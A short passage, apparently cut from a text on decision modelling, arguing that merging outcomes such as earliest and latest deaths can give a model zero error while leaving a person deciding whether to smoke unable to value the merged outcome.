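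However, this works only for payoffs that depend on the model's own variables. A model that merges the earliest deaths with the latest can have an error of 0, but someone deciding whether to smoke can't put a value on the merged outcome without going back to the detailed model.
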